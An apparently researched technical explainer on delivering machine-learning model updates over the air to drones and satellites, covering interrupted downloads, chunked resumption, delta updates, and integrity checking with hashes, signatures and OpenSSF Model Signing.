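# Over-the-air updates of machine-learning models: interrupted downloads, failed integrity checks and unknown behaviour after the update

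## What a model update changes and what must be checked

An over-the-air update is a change to a deployed machine's software or machine-learning model, delivered over a wireless link. Phones and cars have received new software this way for years. Increasingly, these updates deliver models, whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training program derived from data. Here, a platform is any deployed machine that carries such a model, such as a vehicle, satellite, drone, medical device or sensor.

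Models run on platforms such as cars, as well as in data centres, mainly because of delay and limited bandwidth, according to the survey *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Computing on Distributed Intelligence and Model Optimization* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025). A car that has to brake cannot wait for a distant server. But each copy of the model becomes less accurate over time, because its surroundings change while its learned parameters stay the same. This is called concept drift. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which covers models on microcontrollers (single-chip computers with very little memory), proposes regular model updates as the remedy.

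### The model file and what travels with it

Most of a model file is one long run of numbers, the weights. According to the documentation of Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, a common format, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a text header. The header lists every tensor (a block of numbers with a fixed shape) with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the weights. A Safetensors file doesn't record which layer of the network feeds which, so separate code has to supply that structure. Files for LiteRT, Google's runtime for phones and small devices, contain both the weights and the structure. A runtime is the software that loads the model file and computes the model's outputs on the platform's hardware.

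In an invented example, a survey drone photographs the insulators on a power line, and a small classifier on board sorts each photo into one of four classes: intact, cracked, missing, or no insulator in view. The model has five million four-byte weights, so its file is about 20 megabytes. The operator has retrained the model on winter photos and wants to replace version 7 with version 8.

The operator's answer depends on the code and settings around the model as well as on its weights. Before the model runs, other code shrinks the photo to the size the model expects, puts the colour channels in the right order and rescales the pixel values. The model then produces four scores, and a label list turns "the second score is highest" into "cracked". The drone flags the insulator only if that score reaches a threshold, say 0.6. If the developers changed the order of the classes for version 8 but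 the old label list stayed on the drone, the survey would record cracked insulators as intact, with high confidence.

Mistakes of this kind measurably reduce accuracy. *ML-EXray* (2021), which presents a tool for finding faults in on-device models, reports that a different resizing method changes top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first choice is right) by 1–3%. *MLModelScope* (2020) reports that leaving out the step that crops an image to its centre changes top-1 accuracy by between 1.45% and 7.5%. Neither mistake causes a crash, but the model's accuracy is lower than the figure on the test sheet.

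Developers need to test and send the whole update package, which includes the model file, preprocessing settings, label list, thresholds and anything else released with the model. Some formats keep these in one place. Google's *Adding metadata to LiteRT models* describes how to attach such files to the end of a model file as a ZIP archive, and a Google tutorial shows how to add a label file and normalization values to an image model this way. Google's official schema also supports score calibration and vocabularies. However, the LiteRT interpreter loads a model with these additions exactly as it would without them, so the drone's own application code still has to read and apply the settings.

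### From the developer to the running model

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general description of the route in 2021. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2021), in *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*, had firmware in mind, the built-in software of small devices, but they note that the same architecture can deliver arbitrary data. Applied to the drone, it runs like this:

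1. The developer builds the update package and a manifest that describes it, and hands both to the drone's operator, who decides whether to deploy them.
2. A server stores the package. The drone learns that it exists either by asking at intervals or because the server notifies it.
3. The drone fetches the manifest and checks whether its signer has the authority to update this drone. It then downloads the package into permanent storage.
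4. The drone installs the package, stops the old version, verifies the new one again and starts it.

According to Moran and colleagues, a power failure or lost connection during an update must not disable the device, and the device must be able to recover from an update that does not work.

Models are harder to deliver by this route mostly because of their size. The firmware images that Moran and colleagues considered range from a few kilobytes to several megabytes. The drone's model is 20 megabytes, and the weights of a language model take up gigabytes. Over a radio link of 250 kilobits per second, one complete download of the drone's model takes 640 seconds, or nearly eleven minutes.

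Published designs often assume a better connection than that. In *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (2026), a design for mobile-network equipment, an update agent checks for a newer model after every request and decides whether to switch now or later. This assumes that the agent can always reach the version store. *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (2026), which covers factory gateways that run models from the cloud, leaves two tasks to future work: sending retrained models to the fleet and testing with a five-minute network outage.

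### Why model faults are quiet

If a byte changes in a program, there is a fair chance that the processor will meet an invalid instruction or a nonexistent address and the program will stop, although code can also fail silently. Weights have no equivalent of an invalid instruction. All 256 patterns of an eight-bit weight are valid numbers, so a loader that checks only the file cannot distinguish a wrong weight from a right one.

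The source code of Hugging Face's Safetensors loader, *tensor.rs*, shows that it rejects a file whose header it cannot read, whose tensors do not match their shapes, or whose total length is off by even one byte. These checks catch a truncated file, but there is no checksum over the numbers, so a file of the right length with the wrong numbers still loads. The documentation warns that the numbers may even include infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). The loader also accepts a file that contains no tensors. In the forum thread *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*, a user found that the library opened a 16-byte file without an error and returned an empty list of tensors.

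*Orion* (2026), on programming the chip that runs models in Apple devices, describes a bug in which a file writer garbled weights when their layout did not match the expected one. The weights "loaded without error but contained garbage values". The developers added a sensible check for NaN and infinite values after loading, but it does not catch wrong values that are finite.

The effect of damaged bits on a model's outputs depends on where they are. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single random bits in small image classifiers that store most weights as eight-bit integers and a few special values at higher precision. In the classifier ResNet18, one flip among the eight-bit weights lowered accuracy by a median of 0 points, and one flip among the high-precision values lowered it by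 a median of 75. The eight-bit weights hold at least 90% of the bits in each classifier, so a random flip will usually do almost nothing. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) found a similar spread in a small language model after flipping weight bits at random, at a rate of three in every 10,000, in each of 500 runs. The model's predictions of text became catastrophically bad in 26 runs and stayed near normal in most of the others.

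In *FATCAT* (2026), deliberate faults during the loading of a robot model's weights seldom stopped the load, but nearly all the corrupted loads gave grossly wrong motion plans and none failed silently. So heavy damage to high-precision weights is often easy to see in the outputs. Light damage is harder to detect, and the hardest case is intact weights that belong to the wrong version or the wrong camera.

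Someone has to check for failures, because they can look like normal output. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an experience report on a detector of AI-generated images, lists eleven defects, nine of which produced a value inside the normal output range. For instance, a score of 0.0 could mean that a component had broken. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about a class of failures, not an estimate of how common it is.

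### Five questions

Because loading proves so little, an operator has to settle five separate matters before trusting the new model.

1. Did all the bytes arrive?
2. Did they come from the right sender, unchanged?
3. Is this the current version, made for this device?
4. Is this file what is running?
5. Does it behave as tested?

Firmware engineers will recognise the first three questions. Moran and colleagues give a table of decisions that a device must make before it installs anything. The table covers whether the author is trustworthy, whether the update is corrupt, whether it fits the device and how old it is. It has no row for the last two questions.

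An update must be checked for missing bytes. The drone is within reach of its ground station for four minutes per flight, long enough to download 7.5 megabytes, so after two flights it has 15 of the model's 20 megabytes. If the download program reserved the full 20 megabytes at the start, the missing quarter is filled with zeros. The file still has the right length and loads. If the model's last layer is in that quarter, all four scores come out at 0.25, below the threshold of 0.6. The drone then flies the line and flags no cracked insulators, just as it would over a healthy line. Such faults are hard to diagnose from a distance. In *Corrupted download when using the resume option?!*, Satiro (2021) replies to a user of the download program curl who had a corrupted file on a poorly connected device and could not get at the file to inspect it.

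One of three tools for checking that an update came from the right sender, unchanged, is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file. Finding a second file with the same value is infeasible, so if the drone and the developer compute the same hash, they hold the same file.

A signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows that the key holder signed the file. A hash alone cannot show this, because a forger can compute one too.

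A manifest is a signed list of an update's files and their hashes, along with the update's version and the devices it is for. The drone checks the manifest's single signature and then compares each file with its listed hash.

Without such tools, one can tell only that a model file has changed. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis of models on Apple devices, found three families of models whose format allows retraining on the device. It argues that without a signature check, intended personalization and tampering look the same in the file.

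The drone must check that an update is the current version and was made for that device, because a valid signature proves neither. The signature on version 6 remains valid after the operator withdraws that version for missing cracks in low sunlight, so anyone who kept a copy could offer it to the drone again. The fleet may also include drones with a thermal camera, whose update package is authentic and current but won't work on this drone. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested update checks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. A verifier that checked only signatures and hashes accepted six of nine attacks, all of which a fuller set of checks rejected. The updates were document collections for a language assistant, not model weights, but the same manifest checks apply to both.

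An update check must confirm that the new model is running as well as installed. Suppose a drone has received, verified and stored version 8 of its classifier, but the classifier program started before the installation and still holds version 7 in memory. The ground station correctly shows "version 8 installed", but every photo that day goes through version 7.

*Does it behave as tested?* Even if version 8 is complete, authentic, current and running, it may behave differently on the drone because the developers tested it on a workstation and the drone's chip may round numbers differently. The model may also have been faulty from the start, if the winter photos improved it on frosted insulators but made it worse on rusty ones, which version 7 got right. Checking the bytes can't reveal either problem. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also built a correctly signed update that contained false passages,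 and it passed every check on the package. The assistant had answered 30 questions correctly before the update and answered none of them correctly afterwards.

### How connected the platform is: C0 to C4

The difficulty of these questions depends a good deal on how often the platform can reach anyone. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose dividing deployments into five regimes, and they note that this division is not an established standard.

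| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Persistent broadband | In the cloud, or partly there | Continuously, managed by the provider |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours local computing | On the device, with the cloud as fallback | Through frequent synchronization |
| C2, offline-capable | Periodic | On the device | In scheduled windows |
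| C3, disconnected | No routine two-way connection | On the device | As signed files over controlled channels, including one-way links |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | On the device | By hand, for example on removable media |

The labels do not form a strict scale of connectivity. C0 and C1 may have the same connection and differ only in where the model runs. Over-the-air updates are impossible at C4 by definition, so it serves mainly as a limiting case. As connectivity decreases, the authors expect the main danger to shift from data theft over the network to the update supply chain, removable media and insiders.

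The survey drone belongs in C2 because it classifies photos without any link and downloads its updates four minutes at a time. A satellite that passes over its ground station on a schedule also belongs in C2. A platform can also move from one regime to another. If the operator stores the drone for the winter in a shed without radio coverage, it will start up in spring with version 7 and no way to detect that version 9 exists.

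## Interrupted downloads

The survey drone can receive 7.5 megabytes of its 20-megabyte model per flight. It will have the whole file after three flights if its download program keeps what has arrived when the link drops, but it will never finish the download if the program starts again from zero each time.

### Transfer time and contact time

The minimum transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the link. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data*, measured link speeds to and from a working satellite in low Earth orbit. The downlink averaged close to 100 megabits per second (Mbps), but the uplink, which carries updates, averaged about 12 Mbps. At that speed, their example model, the image classifier VGG-16, would take at least 352 seconds (5.9 minutes) to upload, since its 528 megabytes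 equal 4,224 megabits.

A satellite can receive only while it is above a ground station. *SateLight* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for updating satellite software, reports that a satellite typically has four to six contacts a day, each of about ten minutes. VGG-16 therefore fits into one contact if the link holds, but Zhang and colleagues object that 5.9 minutes per satellite is still too long to update a whole constellation within one contact window.

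Many uplinks are far slower. Wen and colleagues give a usual range of tens to a few hundred kilobits per second (kbps) and assume 200 kbps in their calculations. *AI in Space for Scientific Missions* (Ekelund, Vinuesa and colleagues, 2024) describes NASA's Magnetospheric Multiscale mission, four spacecraft that study the Earth's magnetic surroundings. At its uplink rate of 2 kbps, a contact of 15 to 80 minutes carries between 225 kilobytes and 1.2 megabytes. The table applies the same arithmetic to all these links and ignores protocol overhead.

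| Link | Speed | One contact | File | Transfer time | Contacts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey drone (invented) | 250 kbps | 4 min | 20 MB | 10.7 min | 3 |
| Satellite measured by Zhang and colleagues | 12 Mbps | about 10 min | 528 MB | 5.9 min | 1 |
| Satellite at the speed Wen and colleagues assume | 200 kbps | about 10 min | 528 MB | 5.9 hours | 36 |
| Magnetospheric Multiscale | 2 kbps | 15–80 min | 3.7 MB | 4.1 hours | 4 to 17 |

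At four to six contacts a day, the 36 contacts in the third row take six to nine days.

### The cost of restarting from zero

*Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) gives a file copy as an example of a job that starts over after a failure. A transmission error aborts the copy, and the program discards the part that had arrived. The expected total time is easy to derive if the link drops at random moments, at a constant average rate λ, and the program restarts immediately.

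Let T be the time that the transfer takes without interruption. The chance of getting through T without a drop is e^(−λT), so on average the program needs e^(λT) attempts, and all but the last fail. Each failed attempt ends in exactly one drop, so the average number of drops is e^(λT) − 1. Drops also arrive at λ per minute, so over an expected transmission time E their average number is λE. Setting the two equal gives

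E = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ.

*Sequencing, task failures, and capacity* (Zhu, Paul and Aytug, 2025) gives the same formula for machine jobs that have to start over after a breakdown.

An uninterrupted download of VGG-16 at 12 Mbps takes T = 5.87 minutes. If the connection drops every three minutes on average, λT is 1.96 and only one attempt in seven succeeds. The expected transmission time is then 18 minutes, about three times the uninterrupted time. Because the expected time grows exponentially with file size, a file twice as large would take 147 minutes on average, about eight times as long.

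Now suppose that the program splits the file into n chunks and keeps each one that arrives whole. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected time for two jobs in a row is the sum of their separate expected times, and the same reasoning extends to n jobs. Each chunk takes T/n, so

E = n(e^(λT/n) − 1)/λ.

Splitting VGG-16 into 4-megabyte chunks gives 132 chunks, each taking 2.7 seconds to transmit. The expected transmission time falls to 5.91 minutes, less than three seconds above the minimum. This is consistent with a rough estimate in which about two drops occur during the transfer and each wastes half a chunk on average. Neither formula includes the time offline, which chunks cannot shorten.

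The constant drop rate is a simplification. Zhu and colleagues mostly study rates that change over time, as when a network loses more packets at peak hours, and they find no general closed formula for that case. Some transfers also take far longer than the average. Asmussen and colleagues prove that if the uninterrupted time varies without an upper limit, the total time has a heavy tail, so very long delays are much more common than under an exponential distribution. In one version of the model, the expected total time is infinite once the average job lasts as long as the average gap between failures. Real transfers have an upper limit, but a fleet has a milder form of this problem because the same file takes much longer on a vehicle with a weak link, and restarting multiplies the difference.

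Chunks can be too small. *Characterizing Heavy-Tailed Distributions Induced by Retransmissions* (2007) warns that very small packets consist mostly of header, while very large ones risk extreme delays. Suppose each chunk of a download takes c seconds to send, plus h seconds of overhead for the request and reply. The extra time, as a fraction of T, is roughly h/c + λc/2, which is smallest when c = √(2h/λ). With a tenth of a second of overhead and a drop every three minutes, the best chunk takes six seconds to send. That is 9 megabytes at 12 Mbps but about 190 kilobytes on the drone's link.

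A chunk size that suits one link can be bad for another. A 4-megabyte chunk takes 128 seconds at 250 kbps. The drone would finish one chunk per flight and lose most of a second one, so it would need five flights for the model instead of three.

### How a download resumes

To resume, the program must be able to request part of a file. HTTP, the protocol of the web, allows this with a byte range: the request names the first and last byte wanted, and a server that supports ranges sends only those. The drone could use this with chunks of 64 kilobytes, about two seconds each:

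1. The drone downloads the manifest, which gives the model file's length, the chunk size and a hash for each of the 313 chunks. At 32 bytes per hash, the list takes up 10 kilobytes.
2. It creates a temporary file and a progress record. The record holds the hash of the manifest and one bit per chunk, all set to zero.
3. It requests bytes 0 to 63,999, hashes what arrives and compares the result with the list. If they differ, it requests the same range again.
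4. If they match, it writes the chunk to the temporary file, waits until the storage chip confirms the write, and only then sets the chunk's bit to one.
5. On the next flight, it reads the record and requests the first chunk whose bit is still zero.
6. When every bit is one, it reads the whole file back from storage, checks it against the signed manifest and gives it its final name.

The order within step 4 matters. If the drone set the bit first and then lost power, the record would show a chunk that storage never received.

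*Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) uses the term "checkpointing" for restarting a task from the last saved point. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Rover, a runtime for a model that answers questions about images on board a satellite. Running the model heats the computer from 45 °C to its shutdown limit of 55 °C in 48 seconds, but one request about a video can take several minutes. Rover therefore saves intermediate results and, as with download records, marks each as valid only once it is completely written. In orbit, Rover finished most of the requests, while the comparison runtime finished none.

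A plain list of hashes works well for 313 chunks. For a 5-gigabyte language model in chunks of the same size, the list has about 78,000 entries and takes up 2.5 megabytes, a third of what the drone can download in one flight. A Merkle tree lets the device start checking chunks before it holds the whole list. The developer hashes each chunk, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single value is left, the root. The manifest needs to contain only the root.

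For a file of four chunks with hashes h1 to h4, the developer computes a from h1 and h2, b from h3 and h4, and the root from a and b. To check chunk 3, the device needs the chunk and two extra values, h4 and a. It hashes the chunk to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the root. If anyone has changed the chunk, the result won't match.

With 78,000 chunks, the tree has 17 levels, so each chunk needs 17 extra hashes, or 544 bytes. That is under 1% of a 64-kilobyte chunk, and a device that receives chunks in order can reuse most of the hashes. The tree is of little use for the drone's small model, because the full list of hashes is just 10 kilobytes.

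### How resumption goes wrong

If the operator replaces version 8 with version 9 under the same file name after the drone's first flight, the drone fetches the remaining bytes from version 9. Both versions have the same structure, so the lengths match and the combined file loads, with its early layers from one training run and its late layers from another. HTTP can prevent this if the server tags each edition of the file and the drone requests the remaining range only on the condition that the tag is unchanged. Checking chunks against the hashes in version 8's manifest also detects the change, but the drone then keeps requesting a chunk that the server no longer has. Giving every version its own permanent address avoids both problems.

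A related fault occurs with servers that do not support range requests. They ignore the range and send the whole file, with a status code that indicates this. A program that does not check the code may append the whole file to the part it already has.

The progress record can also be lost while the partial file survives. Starting again is safe but wastes contact time. Guessing the progress from the file's length is unsafe if the program reserved the full length at the start. The drone can rebuild the record by hashing the chunks in storage and comparing them with the list of chunk hashes, which requires some storage reads but no radio time.

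An interrupted download is most likely to leave gaps in a full-length file when the program downloads several chunks at once or out of order. The last chunk may arrive before some in the middle, so checking the file's length or its end does not reveal the gaps.

Finally, another program may treat a partial file as complete, for example if the classifier loads whatever appears in its model folder. Safetensors rejects a truncated weight file, but a label list is plain text and has no such check. If the list ends after "missing", the drone has no name for its fourth class, "no insulator in view". The temporary name in step 6 prevents this, provided that the drone treats the package's files as one unit and renames them only after all have passed their checks.

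### Sending less

A smaller update needs fewer contacts. Ekelund and colleagues shrank a network that sorts plasma measurements into four regions of space. Its original 3.7-megabyte file takes four hours to upload at 2 kbps. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 halved the file, and they calculated that 8 bits would reduce it to 0.94 megabytes. Accuracy changed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

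Simplifying the network helped more. A version with one convolutional layer instead of two took up 0.19 megabytes, small enough for even the shortest contact, and matched the original's accuracy of about 94%. A version with a single linear layer needed only 0.04 megabytes. Ekelund and colleagues say that it reached the same accuracy, but only two of its four training runs did, at 95%. The other two stopped at about 90%. They tested on data that scientists had already cleaned on the ground, and caution that the simpler models may be less robust on raw measurements.

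Lossless compression, which restores every bit, is worth trying but usually saves little on 32-bit weights, whose last digits look random.

An update can also leave most of the weights unchanged. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (Du, Doan and colleagues, 2023) concerns networks that discard cloudy images before a satellite sends its data down. One of them, CloudScout, flew on the European satellite PhiSat-1, which limits the model to 5 megabytes so that operators can replace it remotely. Such networks often have to learn from another satellite's images before launch. CloudScout was 92% accurate on images from the satellite whose data it was trained on and 66% accurate on images from a different one.

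Du and colleagues used labelled images from the new sensor to estimate how strongly each weight affects the error, then retrained only the most influential weights. Changing 25% of the weights in CloudScout, or 1% in the much larger ResNet50, worked about as well as changing them all. They ran the tests on a desktop computer, and the method assumes that the satellite can first send down images for people to label.

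The saving is a little smaller than the percentages imply, because the update must also include the positions of the changed weights. One percent of ResNet50 is about 235,000 weights. At four bytes for each value and four for its position, the update is 1.9 megabytes, compared with 94 megabytes for the whole model. At 200 kbps, that cuts the upload time from about an hour to 75 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues use low-rank updates, which represent the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million. During training, their method adds a second pair of tables to capture more complicated changes. It merges this pair into the first before the upload, so the transfer is no larger. They report accuracy competitive with full retraining on four sets of satellite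 images.

### Delta updates and the wrong base

Sending a few weights or two thin tables is a kind of delta update, which sends only the difference from the installed version. SateLight, the system of Wen and colleagues, does this for whole applications. It packs each application into a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. A tool on the ground compares the old and new containers to find the files whose hashes differ, and it compares text files line by line.

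Compiled files need a different method, because one inserted byte shifts everything after it, and a comparison by position would mark almost the whole file as changed. SateLight cuts the file into chunks wherever a hash of the last few bytes meets a fixed condition, such as ending in a certain number of zeros. The cuts depend on the content, so soon after an insertion they match the old ones again, and only the chunks near the change differ. SateLight then lists how many chunks to keep or delete and which to insert, and compresses this list with the new content. The satellite follows the list to rebuild the new file from its old one.

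All of this assumes that the satellite has the old file that the tool used. The published rebuilding procedure takes the old file, the instructions and the new content as input, but none of these identifies the version the tool computed the difference from. An instruction such as "Keep 40 chunks, delete 2" works on any file that is long enough. If the satellite holds another version, the procedure can run to the end and produce a file that no one has built.

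A program patched from the wrong version would probably crash, but in a model the error may go unnoticed. If a drone missed version 7 and still has version 6, it may receive the difference between versions 7 and 8. Adding that difference to version 6 gives weights of the right number and shape, all finite, for a model that nobody trained or tested. SateLight returns to the previous version when an update or a program ends with an error code, which a wrong model that runs normally does not produce.

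To prevent this, the manifest can include the hashes of both the required old file and the finished new one. The drone checks the old file before it starts the update and the new file when it finishes, and requests the full model if either check fails. A version number is a weaker check, because the stored copy may have changed since installation through on-device training, conversion to another number format or a damaged bit. The operator also has to keep a delta for every version still in use, or a chain of deltas that the device applies in order. Platforms that are often offline are the most likely to have missed a version, and they also benefit most from small updates.

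### SateLight's results

Wen and colleagues tested SateLight on ten satellite applications in six programming languages, running on a Raspberry Pi 4B. They had no record of real satellite updates, so they made their own by editing about 10%, 20% or 50% of each application's code. SateLight cut the transfer delay by 56.5% on average compared with the best alternative, which was to send every changed file whole. The cut was about 70% for the smallest edits and 43% for the largest. Every rebuilt application matched the version tested on the ground.

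SateLight saves only a few seconds of uplink time compared with sending just the changed files. The object detector's full container is about 943 megabytes and takes nearly 11 hours to uplink at 200 kbps. After a 10% edit, sending only its changed files takes 6 seconds, and SateLight takes 2. Across all 30 cases, the largest saving over sending the changed files was about 8 seconds. For one image-compression program, SateLight saved less than half a second of uplink but took 7 to 12 seconds longer to rebuild the files on board. That can still be worthwhile because uplink time is scarcer than computing time, but most of the benefit comes from not sending the whole container.

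Wen and colleagues also calculated the delays rather than measuring them. They divided the size of each package by 200 kbps, so the figures do not include dropped links or waiting between contacts. They tried the system in orbit on the satellite BUPT-2, but had time for only one update, of a data-encryption program. A counter of successful commands and the satellite's operators indicated that the update had worked.

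The edits were mostly to comments, log messages and unused variables, and none changed a model's weights. Such edits leave most of a file identical, but ordinary retraining changes nearly every weight slightly, so few chunks would match and the delta would be almost as large as the model. Chunk matching is more useful if the developers freeze most of the weights, as Du and colleagues did, and if the changed weights are close together in the file.

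Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SateLight, note that the system assumes a single satellite and stateless applications, which keep nothing from one run to the next. They also expect links of a few hundred kbps to be too slow to send new weights for gigabyte-sized models, even as deltas. At 200 kbps, one gigabyte takes 11 hours of contact time, or roughly two weeks of passes.

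## Checksums and signatures, and how the check fails

After its third flight, the survey drone has all 20 megabytes of version 8 in storage, and every chunk matches the list of hashes in the manifest. These matches show that the file is correct only if the list is correct, so the drone also needs a way to verify the list.

### What each check proves

The check that needs the least computation is a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. A program treats the file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed 33-bit number using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the 32-bit remainder. The sender transmits this remainder, and the drone repeats the division and compares the two remainders. Errors confined to 32 consecutive bits always change the remainder. Heavier random damage gives an essentially random remainder, which matches the right one about once in 2^32, or 4.3 billion, cases. If one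 download in a thousand arrives damaged, a damaged file will pass about once in 4.3 trillion downloads.

A CRC does not protect against an attacker. The division follows simple algebra, so anyone can calculate values for four neighbouring bytes that produce the remainder they want. Each weight in the drone's model takes up four bytes. An attacker could rewrite the last layer so that the model classifies cracked insulators as intact, then adjust one other weight to restore the old CRC. The model has five million weights, so the attacker can look for one whose new value does little harm to the rest of the model.

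No such shortcut is known for a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, where finding a different file with the same hash would take about 2^256 attempts. But an attacker who can replace both the model and its hash will send a matching pair. The drone must therefore get the 32-byte hash from somewhere the attacker cannot reach, but the 20-megabyte model can come from anywhere.

A signature lets the drone check that the manifest is genuine. The developer's program hashes the manifest and combines the result with the private key to produce the signature, typically 64 bytes. The drone hashes its own copy of the manifest and runs a matching calculation with the signature and the public key. If a single bit of the manifest has changed, the check fails. Only the public key has to be genuine beforehand, and because it stays the same from one version to the next, the operator can install it in the workshop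 before the drone's first flight.

| Check | Accidental damage | Deliberate change | What the drone must be able to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit CRC | Misses about one damaged file in 4.3 billion | Easy to hide | The path that both file and CRC take |
| SHA-256 hash | Misses practically nothing | Infeasible to hide if the reference hash is genuine | The reference hash for each version |
| Signature over a list of hashes | Misses practically nothing | Infeasible to hide without the private key | One public key |

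### Signing a model with several files

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) applies these tools to models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published the format in June 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains the main tool, called model-signing. For the four files of the drone's update package (model, preprocessing settings, label list and thresholds), signing and checking work like this:

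1. The developer puts the four files in one folder, and the tool computes a hash for each.
2. The tool lists each file's path and hash in a standard layout, so that the same files always give the same list.
3. It signs the list with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the list, the signature and the information needed to check them in one separate file, and leaves the model's files as they were.
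5. The drone downloads everything and checks the signature on the list with the public key it already holds.
6. It recomputes the hash of every file in its own storage and compares the results with the list. It accepts the package only if all of them match.

The developer could instead sign each of the four files separately. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises against this because it "could cause integrity drift" and requires more files and checks. On the drone, the version 7 label list and the version 8 model could both have valid signatures even though their classes are in a different order. A single signed list of the files ties the label list to the matching model.

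The tool accepts several kinds of key. With an ordinary key pair, the drone needs only the public key, but the developer has to guard the private one for years. Sigstore's own service avoids this. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service issues a certificate that links the signature to the developer's online identity and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The service also records each signature in a public log, so the developer can spot any made in their name by someone else.

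Whichever kind of key the developer uses, the drone must be set up to accept only the developer's signature, because anyone can sign a model and a stranger's signature is mathematically just as valid. Sigstore's *model_signing* tool therefore has no default for verification, according to its documentation, and the user has to supply a key, a certificate or an expected identity.

### What the signature leaves out

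The signed list contains paths and hashes but no version number or intended device, so it cannot keep out the withdrawn version 6 or the thermal-camera package. Maruseac and colleagues say the format may later include the model version and hardware. Until then, the operator can write both into a fifth file in the folder, which the signature will also cover. The drone's update program has to read that file and act on it, because the signing tool will not.

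A signature does not guarantee a model's quality. CoSAI recommends treating it as a claim by a named party, which the recipient can choose to believe or not. The simplest claim is that a model has a certain hash. Other claims could cover how the developer trained the model or what it scored on a test, and a valid signature would show who made them but not whether they are true.

It also matters when the developer signs the model. Google (2025) states that its approach lets users trust a model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If the developer signs only at publication, an insider can alter the model between training and signing, and the altered version will carry a valid signature. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, again at publication, and after every conversion. If the developer reduces the drone model's weights from 32 to eight bits after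 signing, for example, the old signature no longer matches the file.

### Version and adoption

As of June 2026, the current version of the tool is 1.1.1. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) dates it to October 2025 and still classes it as alpha software, although the project's release notes describe version 1.0 as its first stable release.

NVIDIA, the largest known user of model signing, has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. That document uses DashCamNet, a model for vehicle cameras, as its example. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed models when users uploaded them. Red Hat's *Technology previews* lists model signing as a preview feature.

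These users are mostly model catalogues and software companies. CoSAI lists edge deployment, which means running models on devices such as the drone, among the areas that still need research. So there is good evidence that developers can sign models at scale, but much less evidence about how reliably devices in the field check those signatures.

### How the check fails

If the drone finds a mismatch and rejects the file, the check has worked. A check that the drone cannot complete, or that passes without giving any assurance about the file, is more troublesome.

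The drone may have no reference to compare the download with, perhaps because the operator forgot to upload the signature file or the link dropped before it arrived. The reference may also arrive but be unusable. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the tool added BLAKE3, a newer hash function. A drone with an older version cannot check a package that uses BLAKE3, even if every byte is correct.

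Some programs pass a file when they have no reference to check it against. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) includes sample code for loading a verified model. The code computes the model's hash, then sets "integrity_verified" to true without comparing the hash with anything. It checks signatures only if the caller provides keys, so without keys any readable file passes. The listing shows only the main functions, and the full program may do more. The drone can avoid the problem by downloading the manifest first, which takes only a third of a second, and not starting on the model without it.

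The reference hash may have come over the same untrusted channel as the file. Download pages often show a hash next to the link, which helps against accidental damage but not against someone who controls the page. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) note in *Sentry* that model pages on Hugging Face may list checksums, but users have no certain way to tell whether they are correct. A signature has the same weakness if the public key is delivered with it. NVIDIA's instructions have the user download the certificate from the same service that provides the model and the signature, so an attacker who took over that service could replace all three. Such an attacker could not replace a key that the operator had installed on the device in the workshop.

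A correct archive hash does not show that the files were unpacked correctly. Suppose the operator publishes the four files as a ZIP archive, and the drone checks the archive's hash before unpacking it. If the storage fills up during unpacking, the label list may end after two classes. Or the new thresholds file may have a different name from the old one, so both remain in the folder and the classifier reads the old one. The archive's hash is correct in both cases. OMS avoids this if the drone checks the unpacked folder, since the OMS list refers to individual files. The drone should still check the archive first, because a malicious archive can exploit faults in the unpacking program.

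A file may be missing from the list. By default, the signing tool skips files that belong to the version-control system Git, and the documentation shows how to skip others, such as a README. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer skipped, and the tool can skip them automatically during verification. Skipping a README is harmless, but if the developer skipped the thresholds file because the operator adjusts it for each site, anyone with access to the drone's storage could raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.99. The package would still pass verification, and the drone would report almost no cracks.

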